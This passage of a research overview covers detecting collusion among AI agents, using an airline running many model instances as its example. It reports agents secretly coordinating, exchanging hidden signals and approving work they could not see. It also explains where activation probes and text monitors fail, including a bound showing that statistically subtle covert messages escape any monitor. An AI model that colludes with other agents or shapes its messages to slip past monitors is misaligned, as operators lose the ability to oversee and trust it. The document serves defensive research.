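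The channel caused a small change in how the agents talked, raising the judge's score by 0.51 points on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. When the researchers told the pair to maximize their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15.

For one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers increased the number of paired runs from 10 to 50 and did find a significant rise in coalition advantage. They treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model after it had already shown a large effect.

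The judge was about as reliable as a single human reader. Three people rated 36 transcripts using the judge's three sets of instructions. The judge's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.67 on the simplest question, whether collusion occurred, and at about 0.4 on questions about attempts to influence or deceive other agents. The people also agreed less with one another on the questions about influence and deception.

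Colosseum is harder to apply to a working fleet because it assumes the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. The airline's 1,000 instances form 499,500 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. The airline could start by testing the instances with the most authority. In the hospital problem, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups without it. Twenty high-authority instances form only 190 pairs, which would produce about two false alarms.

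The problems also involve only a single round of decisions, and most teams ran on one model. The airline has no formula for the ideal outcome of a customer's complaint, so it would need a substitute, such as how often two instances approve each other's exceptions compared with those of other instances.

### Reading the models' internal activity

Even when colluding agents write innocent-looking messages, their activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes, may differ from those of an honest agent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, to score each agent in a group and then combined the scores.

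The probes were trained on 50 simulated committee decisions in which four agents discussed a choice and voted. In half of the runs, two of the agents had instructions to push through a particular option. Each probe learned which direction in the activations best separated colluders from honest agents, and scored each agent by its position along that direction.

One way to combine the scores is to take the highest. Another is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. With scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. No method was best in every test, and Rose and colleagues argue that none is likely to be, since the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong their signals are.

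Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across four open models, the best methods scored 1.00 on the committee decisions and at least 0.99 on a blackjack game in which two agents exchanged hidden signals. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews, the best average ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model.

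A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most colluding groups when its false-alarm rate is kept low. On those six kinds of task, the best method for one model caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10 groups in 10,000 colluded, it would find about four of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, because the test included only a few dozen honest groups.

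Detection was also harder in larger groups. With eight agents and two colluders, the method that compares the highest scores with the rest fell from 0.88 to 0.58 for the same model on the six kinds of task, though detection in the blackjack game remained nearly perfect. If honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, the highest score rises with the number of agents, from an average of one standard deviation above the mean among four agents to 3.2 among 1,000. An alarm based on the highest score therefore needs a much higher threshold in a large fleet, so it will miss more colluders.

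The probes also transferred poorly to unprompted collusion. In one test, pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73.

The airline couldn't use any of these methods itself because it rents its model and never sees the activations. It would have to ask the provider to run the probes, or switch to an open model on its own machines.

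### What collusion probes detect

In the tests where probes seemed to detect collusion well, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing the instruction, without detecting whether the agent followed it. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with agents that received the same instruction and refused.

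Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. A second published type of detector, which looks for activations unlike those of normal agents, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt that detector from its description because its code was not public.

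They then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers, and it separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model had read, and left the agents' own replies unchanged, the score fell to 0.61. Most of the apparent success had come from the instruction, though some of the fall may have occurred because the probe had never been trained on inputs without that text.

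The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after a committee has voted, without examining the model. The rule detects nothing before the vote, when an operator could still intervene.

Monitors that read only the public discussion were limited because, in 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest probe caught 86%. Much of that gap exists because the probe had access to the secret instruction, so it doesn't show that the text monitors interpreted the discussion poorly.

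The researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to join, so that they could look for the decision itself. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios. The best version of the probe caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More training examples did not improve it, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not what limited it.

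In one experiment, a collusive goal was trained into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The strongest probe separated agents with this goal from similar agents trained on honest cooperation, with an AUROC of 0.995. At its original threshold, it flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% of the groups trained on honest cooperation and 28% of ordinary ones. An operator would have to reset the threshold using records of its own agents behaving honestly. The probe may also have detected traces of the colluders' writing style left in the model, rather than the goal.

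A probe that recognizes collusive instructions is still useful because it can alert an operator when an outsider slips one into an agent's input, even if the agent would have refused it. But the alarm doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong.

Reading messages can also work better than reading activations. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on published examples of uninstructed collusion, while a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. Rose and colleagues used a similar setup but found that agents stated collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 colluding rounds. The two teams studied different runs, so neither result shows how often colluding agents reveal themselves in general.

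### When detection across organizations must fail

Agents that belong to different companies may meet on a shared platform, for example to bid for an airline's catering contract. If some suppliers' agents secretly agree on who should win, the airline can look for signs of this only in the agents' bids, messages and timing, because it can't read their prompts or activations.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. It combines word patterns, timing, tool calls and a permutation test with a measure of how well the agents' messages predict the outcome over many rounds. It sets its alarm threshold using records from honest agents. The paper's result tables contain illustrative placeholders rather than measurements, so they are not evidence of how well the detector works.

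The theory in the paper doesn't depend on those tables. Let *ε* measure how much the records of colluding agents differ statistically from those of honest ones. This measure is called relative entropy, and it is zero if the two kinds of record are indistinguishable. For any detector with false-alarm rate *f*,

detection rate ≤ *f* + √(*ε*/2).

A detector flags some set of possible records, and honest agents produce a record in that set with probability *f*. The probability for colluders can exceed *f* by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any set of records. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(*ε*/2).

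The table gives the highest possible detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that the monitor sees a quarter of the colluders' messages and that each message contributes independently to the difference.

| Statistical difference *ε* | All messages visible | A quarter of messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.005 | 6% | 3.5% |
| 0.08 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 26% |

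These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse. If *ε* is zero, even a perfect analysis of the records catches colluders no more often than it accuses honest agents. Ghanem concludes that a monitor of this kind can't certify that no collusion took place. Colluders who exchange more information generally have to depart further from normal behavior, so frequent or detailed coordination is easier to detect.

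The limit applies only to the records the monitor examines, so examining more records can raise it. If each of 100 independent bidding decisions adds a difference of 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises from 6% to 51%. The platform would have to keep records over many rounds and link them to the same agents. The airline could also use data that doesn't come from the agents, such as the suppliers' costs, since prices that stay far above costs may reveal a harmful arrangement even if every message looks normal.

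### Separating collusion from legitimate teamwork

Agents that share information, divide tasks and follow each other's advice may be doing what their operator wants. The studies differ on when cooperation becomes collusion, and only some compare colluding agents with agents that cooperate honestly.

| Study | What it treats as evidence of collusion | Honest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Murtuza | Relay vocabulary and patterns of edits | Shuffled names, but no sample of permitted teamwork |
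| Nakamura and colleagues | Gains for a small group, and a judge's rating of its messages | The same team without a private channel |
| Rose and colleagues | Communication together with harmful actions | Groups with no colluders and no private channel |
| Mohsin and Rahman | Acting on a collusive goal | Agents that use a private channel for honest purposes |
| Ghanem | Departure from honest agents' records | Planned, with no measurements yet |

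Rose and colleagues let the operator decide what counts as harm, because it is unclear whether AI models have interests of their own that collusion could serve. They would like to require proof that the agents' communication caused the harm, but that would mean rerunning events without the messages, which is rarely possible. In practice, they accept communication followed by harmful actions as sufficient evidence. Under this rule, two instances that exchange notes and then make the same honest mistake could count as colluders. Rose and colleagues say that the agents that approved work they couldn't see may also have simply judged badly rather than colluded.

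Nakamura and colleagues give an example of agents colluding without being instructed to, but it is hard to distinguish from good teamwork. On a private channel, one agent tells another that it is taking a high-priority task that suits its skills, and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

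Mohsin and Rahman tested the distinction most directly. They gave some agents a private channel and an extra instruction, but an honest purpose. The detector that looks for unusual activations flagged 76% of these agents, compared with 19% of agents with no extra instruction. The probe trained on agents' own choices also made its worst false alarms on honest teams, apparently because it responded to any private agreement.

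Ghanem's method would have similar trouble with suppliers that respond to the same public news. If fuel prices rise and all the bids rise together, they become statistically related without any secret agreement. Records of honest bidding from earlier periods of rising fuel prices would help the detector recognize this.

The airline can make the distinction easier by deciding in advance which instances may communicate, through which channels and for what purpose. It could allow notes in booking records but limit them to fixed fields, such as the reason for a delay. Using any other channel would then break a rule, and staff could close that channel without having to work out what the agents intended. The airline would still need to compare the notes with refunds and other outcomes to find misuse of the permitted channel. It should measure false alarms on days when its instances have good reason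 to cooperate closely, such as when a storm forces them to rebook thousands of passengers.
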